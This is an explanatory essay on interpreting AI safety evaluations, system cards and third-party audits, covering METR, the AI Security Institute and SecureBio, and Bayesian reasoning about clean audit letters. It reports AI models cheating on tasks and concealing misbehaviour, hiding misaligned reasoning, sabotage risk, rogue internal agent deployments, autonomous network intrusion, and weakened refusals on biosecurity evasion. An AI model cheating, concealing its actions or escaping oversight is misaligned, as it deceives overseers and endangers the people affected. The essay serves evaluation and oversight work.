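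The score also depends on which version of o3 was tested. A developer may test several versions before release, with different safeguards. If a version refuses some questions, its score partly reflects those refusals, and a reader who treats the score as a measure of knowledge will underestimate what the model knows.

Elicitation could change the meaning of a score just as much. OpenAI describes results like these as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts, more computing time or several attempts might raise the score. A score of 59 per cent is probably near the model's limit if testers spent weeks trying to improve it, but it may not be if they spent one afternoon.

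The human experts took the harder version, so their score should be compared with o3's 44 per cent. Using the 59 per cent figure would flatter the model. Reed and colleagues note the same problem with the human scores they add to Google's chart. With those scores added, Gemini 2.5 Pro beats the experts on three of six tests and is plausibly level with them on the rest. Google's own chart compares it only with older Gemini models, so readers could see progress but not whether it was worrying.

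Suppose OpenAI had decided in advance to investigate further if o3 clearly beat o1. The easier version of the test would not have triggered an investigation, while the harder one probably would have. Setting a threshold in advance is useful mainly because a developer that picks one afterwards can always find one that its model hasn't reached. But the threshold only works if the test can detect the difference between the models.

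### The same questions for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 shows how practice has changed. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mowshowitz's commentary on the card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), quotes results from an exercise in which teams worked on biology tasks with the model's help.

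| Item | What Anthropic reports | How it affects the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Results for Mythos, which has looser safeguards than Fable | They show what the model can do, but not what Fable will agree to do |
| Elicitation | Teams had "significant operational issues", not all of them the model's fault | The model may be capable of more than the results suggest |
| Human comparison | Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 | The result has a practical meaning, but it is an estimate |
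| Threshold | Anthropic's second biology threshold not crossed; no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Mowshowitz asks what score would have crossed it |

The human comparison is much more informative than a percentage alone. Of the 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model. But people who have just used a tool may misjudge how they would have done without it, so a second group working without the model would provide stronger evidence.

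The threshold is still the weak point. The estimated time saved nearly doubled from one model to the next, while the feasibility scores stayed low. A reader can't tell from these figures whether Anthropic would have reached a different conclusion at 30 working days, or at 5 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision and thinks such a modest improvement is unlikely to have crossed the threshold, but doubts that this method would warn of a sudden jump.

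Anthropic may have good reason to weigh all the evidence together instead of relying on one number. Reed and colleagues accept this, and ask only for an indicative set of results that would suggest a much higher risk. The developer could revise that set later. Anthropic could still use its judgment, and outsiders could see when it had changed its mind.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate headings for the tests used to assess "High" biological capabilities, the tests for "Critical" ones, and additional tests included for information. This makes it a little easier to see which results bear on which rating. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated the model High for biology and chemistry and Critical for cybersecurity.

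*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes descriptions of several newer tests. In one, Bio-Probe, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI based the questions on 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Using unpublished results is a good way to ensure the model hasn't already seen the answers, and because OpenAI gives the number, readers can see that the sample is small. OpenAI also labels the test exploratory, so nobody should treat a low score as proof of safety.

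### Reporting beyond the leading companies

Reed and colleagues have the impression that cards have become more detailed over time. But outside this small group of cards, the public record of AI testing is still thin. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that collects published results and flags what is missing from each. The tool covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, on tests of all kinds.

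At least one basic fact needed to repeat the test, such as the wording of the prompt or the limit on the length of the answer, was missing for 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, test and scoring method. Where developers and outsiders had reported on the same thing, outsiders had supplied 16.6 per cent of these facts and developers none.

The tool relies on public databases and automatic extraction, so it may miss a setting that a developer reports deep inside a PDF, though a buyer comparing several models would probably miss it too.

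For 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and test, only one party had published a score, so readers can't check it against another. When several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 per cent threshold in about half the cases, which suggests that such checks are needed. Different prompts and settings can produce different scores, so this doesn't mean that anyone cheated.

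Benchmark names can also mislead. Reuel and colleagues cite a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4 per cent on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Their tool traces the score to one part of a smaller version of the test, run by the firm Artificial Analysis. The score may be correct, but it covers less than the name suggests.

### How developers report outside testing

Developers can invite outsiders to test a model and then describe the results in its system card. Leading developers often name these assessors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) names Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, in its section headings. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 has sections on tests by METR and the AI Security Institute. OpenAI also credits one of the GPT-6.2 biology tests, a simulation of laboratory work, to Sequitur Research.

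Naming the assessor is useful because readers can then contact it or look for its own report, but the card may still give little detail. The section on Apollo's alignment tests in the GPT-6 Astra card takes up less than a page (p. 43). In the summary of its September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that METR's testing "produced findings consistent with this assessment". Readers learn that METR broadly agreed, but not how thoroughly it tested the model or whether it had reservations.

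Brundage and colleagues point out that outside assessors usually get access through individual contracts, and the public rarely sees the terms. An assessor's own report is better evidence than the developer's summary, though the contract may limit what the assessor can publish.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows what such a report can add, because it gives the dates and the versions. The group got access on October 26, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and received updated versions on November 6. It delivered its final report on November 13, which left OpenAI four days to consider it before releasing the model. STREAM calls for developers to provide this kind of information, because a finding that arrives just before a launch is harder to act on.

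OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds separate filters that can block them. SecureBio tested versions with both safeguards, with only the refusal training, and with neither. With the filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening, whereas earlier models had usually refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request in the test. All versions consistently refused the requests when both safeguards were on.

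A developer could accurately summarise these results as "the model refused every request with production safeguards on", which is the most relevant fact for ordinary users. But that summary would omit that, for a time, the refusals depended almost entirely on the filters, so anyone who got past them would have met little resistance. The repair is encouraging, although a perfect score on the test that prompted it is weaker evidence than a perfect score on a new test.

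SecureBio published its account 15 days after the release, on December 2, so a retailer that chose its model in launch week would have had only OpenAI's card.

### The AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

The UK's AI Security Institute published its own results the day before SecureBio did. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. Its abstract, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), adds that the network had been through a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in.

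GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra might still fail sometimes, but a model that succeeded only 78 per cent of the time would have a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all 12 runs (0.78¹²).

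Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the conditions readers need to know to interpret this result: the model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

The safeguards were off, so the test measured what the model can do, and the institute warns that the results don't reflect the public version. The public version might refuse a request to attack a company. The results still matter to defenders, who have to plan for attackers who get past the safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards were off too, so it probably failed because it lacked the skill, not because it refused.

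The task was easier because there were no defenders, who in a real company might notice the intruder and cut off its access. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that the institute gave the same warning in April about Claude Mythos Preview, which solved a weaker network in three of ten attempts. There is some evidence that defenders would have made a difference. GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in, but *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, another outside assessor, gives the two models almost the same average success rate on evasion tasks, at 52 and 51 per cent respectively.

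The setup error also made the test easier, though how much depends on whether the model's attacks relied on the extra access. If they did, the result describes an intruder who starts with more access than the institute intended. The comparison between the models should still hold, provided that all three had the same extra access. Of the test's conditions, the setup error is the one a developer's summary would be most likely to omit, since "solved in all 12 runs" is accurate without it. The institute disclosed the error even though it was its own mistake, which is a good reason to trust the rest of its account.

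Some coverage made the result sound simpler than it was, even though the conditions had been published. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the time of the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9. Constantin does report that the safeguards were off, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to reassess their resilience now. That advice seems right despite the three conditions, because attackers can also start with stolen access, and many companies have nobody watching their networks at night.

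The institute's result seems to conflict with Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", but both may be right. The two assessors used different targets and may mean different things by "hardened". The missing defenders and the head start could also explain some of the difference.

Irregular's scores have the same problem as o3's 59 per cent. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100 per cent of Irregular's simulated network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 94 per cent, which makes the two models look nearly equal. But on the institute's harder network, one succeeded in every completed run and the other in none.

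## METR's redacted reports on OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers

METR, the nonprofit whose SOC 2 report is described above, has been testing models with developers' help since 2023. Developers give it confidential information, so it often can't publish some of the reasons for its conclusions. Between August 2025 and November 2026 it worked under several sets of terms, and it published enough about them to compare what the companies supplied, what they could remove, and how much readers learned about what was missing.

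### GPT-5 and the assurance checklist

In August 2025 METR published an evaluation of whether OpenAI's GPT-5, or models soon to follow it, might lead to a catastrophic loss of human control. METR could test GPT-5 and examine its written reasoning, but only OpenAI knew some of the facts METR needed. For example, a model might score badly because its training had suppressed an ability, or because OpenAI had a better way of running it that METR hadn't seen.

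METR therefore wrote an "assurance checklist" of assumptions for OpenAI to confirm. For GPT-5, the assurances covered the model's expected capabilities, the pressures in its training, elicitation, and the tools and opportunities it had. In November 2025, METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers for the later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The table gives most of those answers in plainer words, with the reason each one matters.

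| Subject | What OpenAI told METR | What follows if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Nobody had artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | The test results could be misleading |
| Expected ability | METR's results fitted the trend from the growth in training compute | The model may be hiding what it can do |
| Elicitation | METR had received any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically | The model can do more than METR saw |
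| Other evidence | OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted METR's main results | OpenAI may know that METR is mistaken |
| Use inside OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety work | The model has more chances to do damage than METR assumed |

METR assumed that these statements were true without verifying them. For another assumption, about its forecast of future models, its table records only that OpenAI "shared confidential information". Readers can infer that this information didn't make METR abandon the forecast, but they can't tell how well the information supported it.

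OpenAI's answers still have some value, because a false one would mean that the company had misinformed a named outsider in writing, and some of its staff would probably know. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) states that OpenAI's answers about GPT-5 made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. That seems reasonable if the concern is lying, but an honest mistake by OpenAI would have raised METR's confidence just as much.

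OpenAI reviewed the GPT-5 report before METR published it. When a reader on the forum LessWrong asked about redactions, METR's Lucas Sato listed three: details and specific language from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on August 1. He said none affected METR's conclusions or tone. The context about the interim report may be the most useful to an outsider, who might want to know what OpenAI did with METR's interim findings in the six days before it published its system card on August 7.

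METR's later reports on OpenAI's models set out the terms more fully. In its summary of tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) says that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. They informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR didn't change any conclusions because of the review. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat such an evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

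OpenAI evidently didn't use its right of approval to remove everything embarrassing. The same summary reports that METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same set-up, and that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour. This is good evidence of how OpenAI used that right in this case, but weaker evidence of what it would do with a conclusion that could delay a release.

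### What a shorter version loses

Sato thought the section on METR's evaluation in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) was clearer than METR's report about which version METR had tested. It was gpt-5-thinking, one of six versions named in the card, but METR's report didn't make this clear. A reader who saw only "GPT-5" might have applied the results to the faster version that answers most questions in ChatGPT.

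A short version usually loses more than it gains, as the card for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows. The card's summary, quoted earlier, has only a brief statement that METR's findings agreed with Anthropic's. According to the fuller account that METR (2026) approved for the same card, METR relied mainly on its knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It ran only a few tests of its own, during ten business days of access.

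METR also called this assessment "preliminary" and limited it to how well the model could do AI research. METR drafted the text, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version. A retailer choosing a model for its refund agent would miss all of this if it read only the summary, and might reasonably think METR had spent weeks attacking the model and found nothing wrong.

A company could likewise quote a number accurately and still give readers the wrong idea. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the time a human expert needs for software tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded the attempts with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

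### Both versions of Anthropic's sabotage report

METR tried a different approach with Anthropic, which had written a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little "sabotage risk". This is the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute to a later catastrophe, for instance by undermining safety research. From August 20, 2025, a small METR team could read the full draft and the version with Anthropic's proposed redactions. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the argument and the redactions.

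Readers of a redacted document can see the marked redactions, but they can't check whether the company also cut sentences without marking them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) confirms that Anthropic marked every redaction where it occurred. The redacted passages were fairly small and dealt with how Anthropic filters data and trains models, how its models differ from one another, and how its internal research was going.

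METR judged the redactions by their scope, Anthropic's stated reasons for them, the balance between secrecy and the public interest, and whether they mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic cited the danger of misuse and commercial sensitivity. METR agreed that the redacted text fell into these categories, and thought publishing it would have done little for transparency or safety and might even have done some harm.

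Only two pieces of information missing from the public report were material to METR's assessment. The first was an estimate of how much more "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method, Anthropic had used for Opus 4. The second was details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Both helped to rule out a sudden jump in ability. On METR's advice, Anthropic described in the public report the kind of information it had shared. Readers therefore know which parts of the argument rest on withheld information, but neither they nor METR could directly verify the compute estimates.

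METR agreed that the risk was low. But it thought Anthropic was too confident both that the model couldn't hide simple misaligned reasoning and that the model's awareness of being tested hadn't distorted the results. It also wanted to know how Anthropic had decided that some kinds of sabotage were too complex for the model. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response.

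METR had also given the checklist to Anthropic. One question was whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which could make that reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Anthropic first indicated that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. A large company can be wrong about what its own teams have done, and METR would have repeated the mistake if it had accepted the first answer.

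METR also tried to check the answers with staff who hadn't seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one, who didn't contradict the company in any substantial way. One interview is very little evidence. If one employee in five knew enough to notice a false answer, METR would miss it 80 per cent of the time with one interview and about 4 per cent with fifteen (0.8¹⁵).

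METR has published all the questions it asked Anthropic but none of the direct answers. Anthropic checked METR's review before publication, under a mutual non-disclosure agreement, and made no changes.

### Reviewing an argument and building one

METR's work on the sabotage report was mostly a review of Anthropic's argument, rather than an independent investigation. Anthropic chose the nine routes to disaster and supplied most of the evidence, and METR looked for weak steps. METR could ask for more information and did so, but it followed the company's argument in choosing where to look. A reviewer working this way may notice that the evidence doesn't support the conclusion, but is unlikely to find a problem in an area the company left out.

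One advantage of this kind of review is that the company commits itself to specific claims, which an outsider can test without first learning how the whole company works. Another is that the findings can be unfavorable to the company. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR (2026) concluded in its original review that the report did not adequately support this claim.

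The February report also shows why readers shouldn't judge secrecy by the number of redactions. METR notes in its updated review that there were no specific redactions for it to comment on, but Anthropic's argument relied heavily on private evidence, such as internal tests and a staff survey, that the report only summarised. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Because a company can summarise evidence without redacting anything, readers may think they are seeing everything.

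### Four developers in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents that developers use inside their own companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them very hard to stop. This matters little for a retailer's refund agent, but it does affect how far one can trust the companies that build the models.

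Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full written reasoning. They also shared private information about what the models could do, how the companies used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

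The companies had no right to approve that final text. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made small changes to improve accuracy or add information. This was a clear improvement on the GPT-5 terms, since a company that disliked the report's conclusion could not stop METR from publishing it.

The companies had other ways to limit what readers saw. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the release of its information. Companies could also redact or anonymise private facts about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only when it thought the redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions, and it admits that this judgment was subjective. It left out some interesting supporting details without telling readers where.

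METR acknowledges that it had a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions because it wanted to protect its relationships with the companies. It also says it sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Dropping claims it couldn't defend was good practice. But comparisons would have helped buyers choose between developers, and METR had more private information for making them than almost anyone else.

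### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR next studied Anthropic in more depth, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had a small team at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

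METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the main finding significant despite its limits. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the analysis, and METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

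Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to say that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions, but that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss.

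Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers speed up their work. That is a serious reason if one thinks AI is already advancing too quickly, though the same information is presumably valuable to competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, and that evaluators with deep access should share evidence and reasoned conclusions instead. In this case, readers got the conclusions but much less of the evidence.

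The loss is greater because the evidence was ambiguous. Much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to put it together. Even a published number can be hard to interpret, such as METR's estimate, which falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. As Bot Mutiny explains, either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Outside researchers can debate that gap because METR published it, but they can't debate evidence they haven't seen.

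Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had raised this problem a few weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that it is premature to talk of auditors "verifying" safety claims, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. An accountant can keep a client's files private because accountants broadly agree on how to read them. Nobody has comparable rules for deciding whether AI has doubled the speed of research, so METR's conclusion depends more on judgment and needs more open criticism.

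The same access let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but called it plausible that the overall speedup had passed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

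The public sentence was accurate, because 1.97 is less than two, but few readers would have guessed that the figure was so close to two. Brinsa reports METR's view that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader with only the public version would have had little reason to suspect this.

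The terms did not improve steadily from one report to the next, as the table shows.

| METR's work | What the company could do to METR's text | What readers learned about removals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Review it before publication | Three kinds of removal, listed by an employee in a forum comment |
| Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Review it before publication; it made no changes | Anthropic marked the gaps in its own report, and two pieces of missing information were material |
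| Four developers, February to March 2026 | Remove private facts, or leave without notice, but not approve the final text | Nothing important missing except where noted |
| Anthropic's August report on misalignment, October 2026 | Veto or redact the review; it did neither | No redactions |
| Research speed at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Remove any non-public information | Most of the best evidence missing, with a table of what METR could and couldn't discuss |

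Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new approach to evaluators, so the veto in October 2026 may not be a step back. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, called their review "relatively lightweight", and expected different terms in future.

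### Testing the statement about redactions

METR states at the top of the Frontier Risk Report that, except where noted, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". Readers can't see the redacted text, so they have to rely on METR's statement about its importance.

If METR is honest and has good judgment, the statement makes it hard for a company to use redactions to make METR's conclusions look better supported than they are. Suppose Google had shown METR the record of a serious incident, METR had raised its risk estimate as a result, and Google had then removed the incident from the public report. METR would have had to tell readers that something important was missing.

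METR's statement is almost no evidence about facts that METR never saw. If a company had withheld the incident record, there would have been nothing to redact, and METR would have made the same statement. In the terms used earlier, the likelihood ratio for a hidden incident of this kind is one. METR also had a questionnaire in this exercise, which makes it harder for a company to stay silent about a subject. But Anthropic's first answer about training pressure shows that even a cooperating company can give a wrong answer to a direct question.

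The statement also leaves smaller gaps. Ten redacted details might each be unimportant to METR's conclusions but together change a reader's impression of a company. The statement doesn't cover claims that METR itself chose to leave out, since those aren't redactions, or companies that left early. If a fifth developer had received an alarming private report in March and withdrawn, the public report would still have named four companies and included the same statement.

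METR chose the word "important" and decided which missing facts met that description. An assessor that depended on the companies could always decide that the missing facts didn't matter, which would make its statement worthless. The strongest evidence that METR doesn't do this is from November 2026, when it told readers that its report on Anthropic left out most of the best evidence. Because METR's statement can be unfavorable to a company, a favorable one is more informative. It would be more informative still if someone outside METR had read the missing passages and agreed.

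### Who pays METR and what it needs from developers

METR's independence is easiest to judge on funding. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies or made at their direction. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* confirms that METR takes no payment for its evaluations. The SOC 2 auditors and penetration testers described earlier, by contrast, are paid by clients who can hire someone else next year.

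METR gets its money mainly from donations by foundations and individuals, including The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and The Pew Charitable Trusts. The UK's AI Security Institute also funds it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. With this much funding from other sources, no developer can threaten METR by cancelling a fee.

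But METR does accept what it calls "significant" free use of models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It uses this access for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators exclude anyone who holds its equity or depends on it financially or operationally. METR probably meets these criteria, because it could afford to pay for at least some of what it now gets free. Its conflict-of-interest policy also commits it to disclosing in its reports any conflict it hasn't been able to deal with.

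METR can't buy access to unreleased models and private data. Without the companies' consent, it can still test models after release, as it did with several from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, but only with the access any outsider has. Its recent reports are valuable because companies gave it more access, which they can withdraw. One reader commented under the Frontier Risk Report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That may be less true since Anthropic signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators, but a company can still choose a more accommodating evaluator.

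METR's secrecy rules limit what readers can infer from its silence. METR (2026) tells staff not to comment on developers using non-public information, and warns that even confirming that METR has no access to a model reveals information. These rules are reasonable, since no developer would share its secrets with an assessor whose staff discussed them on social media. But if a company withdrew from an assessment after a bad private report, METR's staff couldn't warn anyone, and outsiders would hear no more from METR than if it had never examined the company.

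## How far a clean summary should change a reader's estimate

A retailer that reads a favourable summary, even from an assessor as independent of fees as METR, still has to decide how much to lower its estimate of the risk. It can calculate this with Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, if it can estimate how often sound and unsound systems would get the same summary.

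### Bayes' rule and a clean letter

The formula is simplest with odds, which here means the chance that a system is sound divided by the chance that it isn't:

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how probable the document is if the system is sound with how probable it is if the system is unsound. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) uses the same rule to show that a certificate should raise a reader's confidence only if trustworthy companies get it more often than untrustworthy ones. If DeepDelver is right that hundreds of Delve's clients got the same results whatever they did, the ratio for those reports was close to one.

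Suppose 20 of every 100 agent vendors have a serious flaw in their product (these numbers are invented). The odds that a vendor's product is sound are then 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. Every vendor hires a testing firm. The scope covers half of the serious flaws, and the testers find 60 per cent of those, so they find six of the 20 and miss 14. Vendors publish a letter only if the testers found nothing.

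All 80 sound vendors publish a letter, and so do 14 of the 20 flawed ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43, which raises the odds that a vendor is sound from 4 to 1 to about 5.7 to 1. The chance of a serious flaw falls from 20 per cent to about 15. With full scope, the testers would miss the flaws at only eight of the 20 flawed vendors, the ratio would be 2.5, and the chance would fall to about 9 per cent.

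The result also depends on what vendors do when the testers find something.

| How vendors get a clean letter | Vendors with a letter, out of 100 | Of these, vendors with a serious flaw | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half scope; publish only if testers found nothing | 94 | 14 | 15% |
| Full scope; publish only if testers found nothing | 88 | 8 | 9% |
| Half scope; fix every flaw found, then everyone gets a letter | 100 | 14 | 14% |
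| Half scope; up to five tests, no repairs | 99 | 19 | 19% |
| Half scope; as many tests as it takes, no repairs | 100 | 20 | 20% |

If vendors fix everything the testers find, the chance of a flaw is 14 per cent, slightly below 15 because the six repaired vendors now count as sound. But every tested vendor gets the same letter, so the word "clean" adds no information beyond the fact that the test took place and the repairs worked. If vendors can keep hiring testers until one finds nothing, the letter provides no evidence of security. A typical letter could fit any of these rows, so a buyer should ask how many tests the vendor commissioned and what it repaired.

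The starting figure of 20 per cent is a guess, and readers will disagree about it. In the first row, someone who starts at 5 per cent ends at about 4, and someone who starts at 50 ends at about 41. The odds form is useful because these readers can still agree on the likelihood ratio.

The test's scope is probably the retailer's biggest problem. If an ordinary web test covers only a tenth of the serious flaws in an AI agent, a clean letter lowers a reader's estimate of the chance of a serious flaw from 20 per cent to 19.

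### Several letters and old letters

If a vendor sends clean letters from five firms that all tested the same half of the product, the chance of a flaw falls to about 11 per cent. Multiplying the odds of no flaw by 1.43 for each letter would give 4 per cent, which is too low because repeated tests find nearly all the flaws in that half but none in the other. The retailer's bundle has the same problem if neither the auditor nor the penetration tester tried to fool the agent.

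Letters also lose value as the product changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds, and to withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions change. Suppose each monthly update to the retailer's agent has a 2 per cent chance of introducing a new serious flaw. After three updates, the estimated chance of a serious flaw rises from 15 per cent back to 20.

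### No failures in 300 attempts

A tester who tries an attack many times can report more than "clean". If a large number of independent attempts, n, all fail, the "rule of three" gives a 95 per cent upper confidence limit of about 3 ÷ n on the attack's success rate. For 300 attempts, the limit is about 1 per cent. If the true rate were 1 per cent, all 300 attempts would fail only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049), and if it were higher, they would all fail even less often.

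A limit of one per cent may still be too high. If a busy agent receives 10,000 hostile messages, that limit allows for up to 100 successful attacks. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 attempts without a success.

The rule works well for mistakes on ordinary requests. A vendor could pick 300 refund requests at random, count the wrong answers, and expect a similar rate next month. The rule is a poor guide to attacks because attackers don't pick messages at random. They drop what fails, improve what nearly works and copy what has worked for others. A tester may also learn little more from 300 small variations on one trick than from a single attempt.

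Anthropic's public challenge shows how this can go wrong. After five days without a success, and assuming all 339 participants had started, the rule would have put the share who could succeed below 0.9 per cent. Two days later, four participants, or 1.2 per cent, had succeeded. The limit was only slightly too low, but if one of the four had posted a working method online, the success rate for everyone else could have jumped to nearly 100 per cent.

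### Estimating the flaws that two testers missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method gives a rough estimate of undiscovered flaws. Suppose one firm finds 12 flaws, and another, working separately on the same version, finds 10, including six that the first firm also found. The second firm therefore found half of the flaws the first firm found. If it also found half of all the flaws, there are about 20 (12 × 10 ÷ 6). The two firms found 16 between them, so about four remain undiscovered.

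With numbers this small, a slight change in the overlap changes the estimate a lot. It would be 30 if the firms had shared four flaws and 15 if they had shared eight. The estimate also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that one firm's success with a flaw doesn't make the other's more likely. In practice both firms tend to find the easy flaws, which makes the overlap large and the estimate too low. If one firm specialises in login systems and the other in prompts, they will share few findings even if together they have found nearly everything, and the estimate will be too high.

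The method can't detect flaws of a kind neither firm looked for. If neither firm planted hostile text for the agent to read, the agent could have 50 weaknesses to such text and the estimate would still be 20.

Outsiders can rarely check whether two assessments found the same flaws, because most summary letters give only counts by severity. Meta's two published reports on WhatsApp's AI service are an exception. A reader could match their findings one by one, although the two firms may have examined different versions or parts of the service.

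### Privacy seals on websites

In the invented example, sound vendors get letters more often than flawed ones. Edelman studied a real certificate for which the opposite was true. The certifiers TRUSTe and BBBOnLine sold privacy seals, which websites displayed on their sign-up and payment pages. To find out which sites deserved trust, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, whose advisory board included Edelman. SiteAdvisor's automated systems gave each site a different email address and counted the junk mail each address received. They also installed the programs that sites offered and checked them for spyware.

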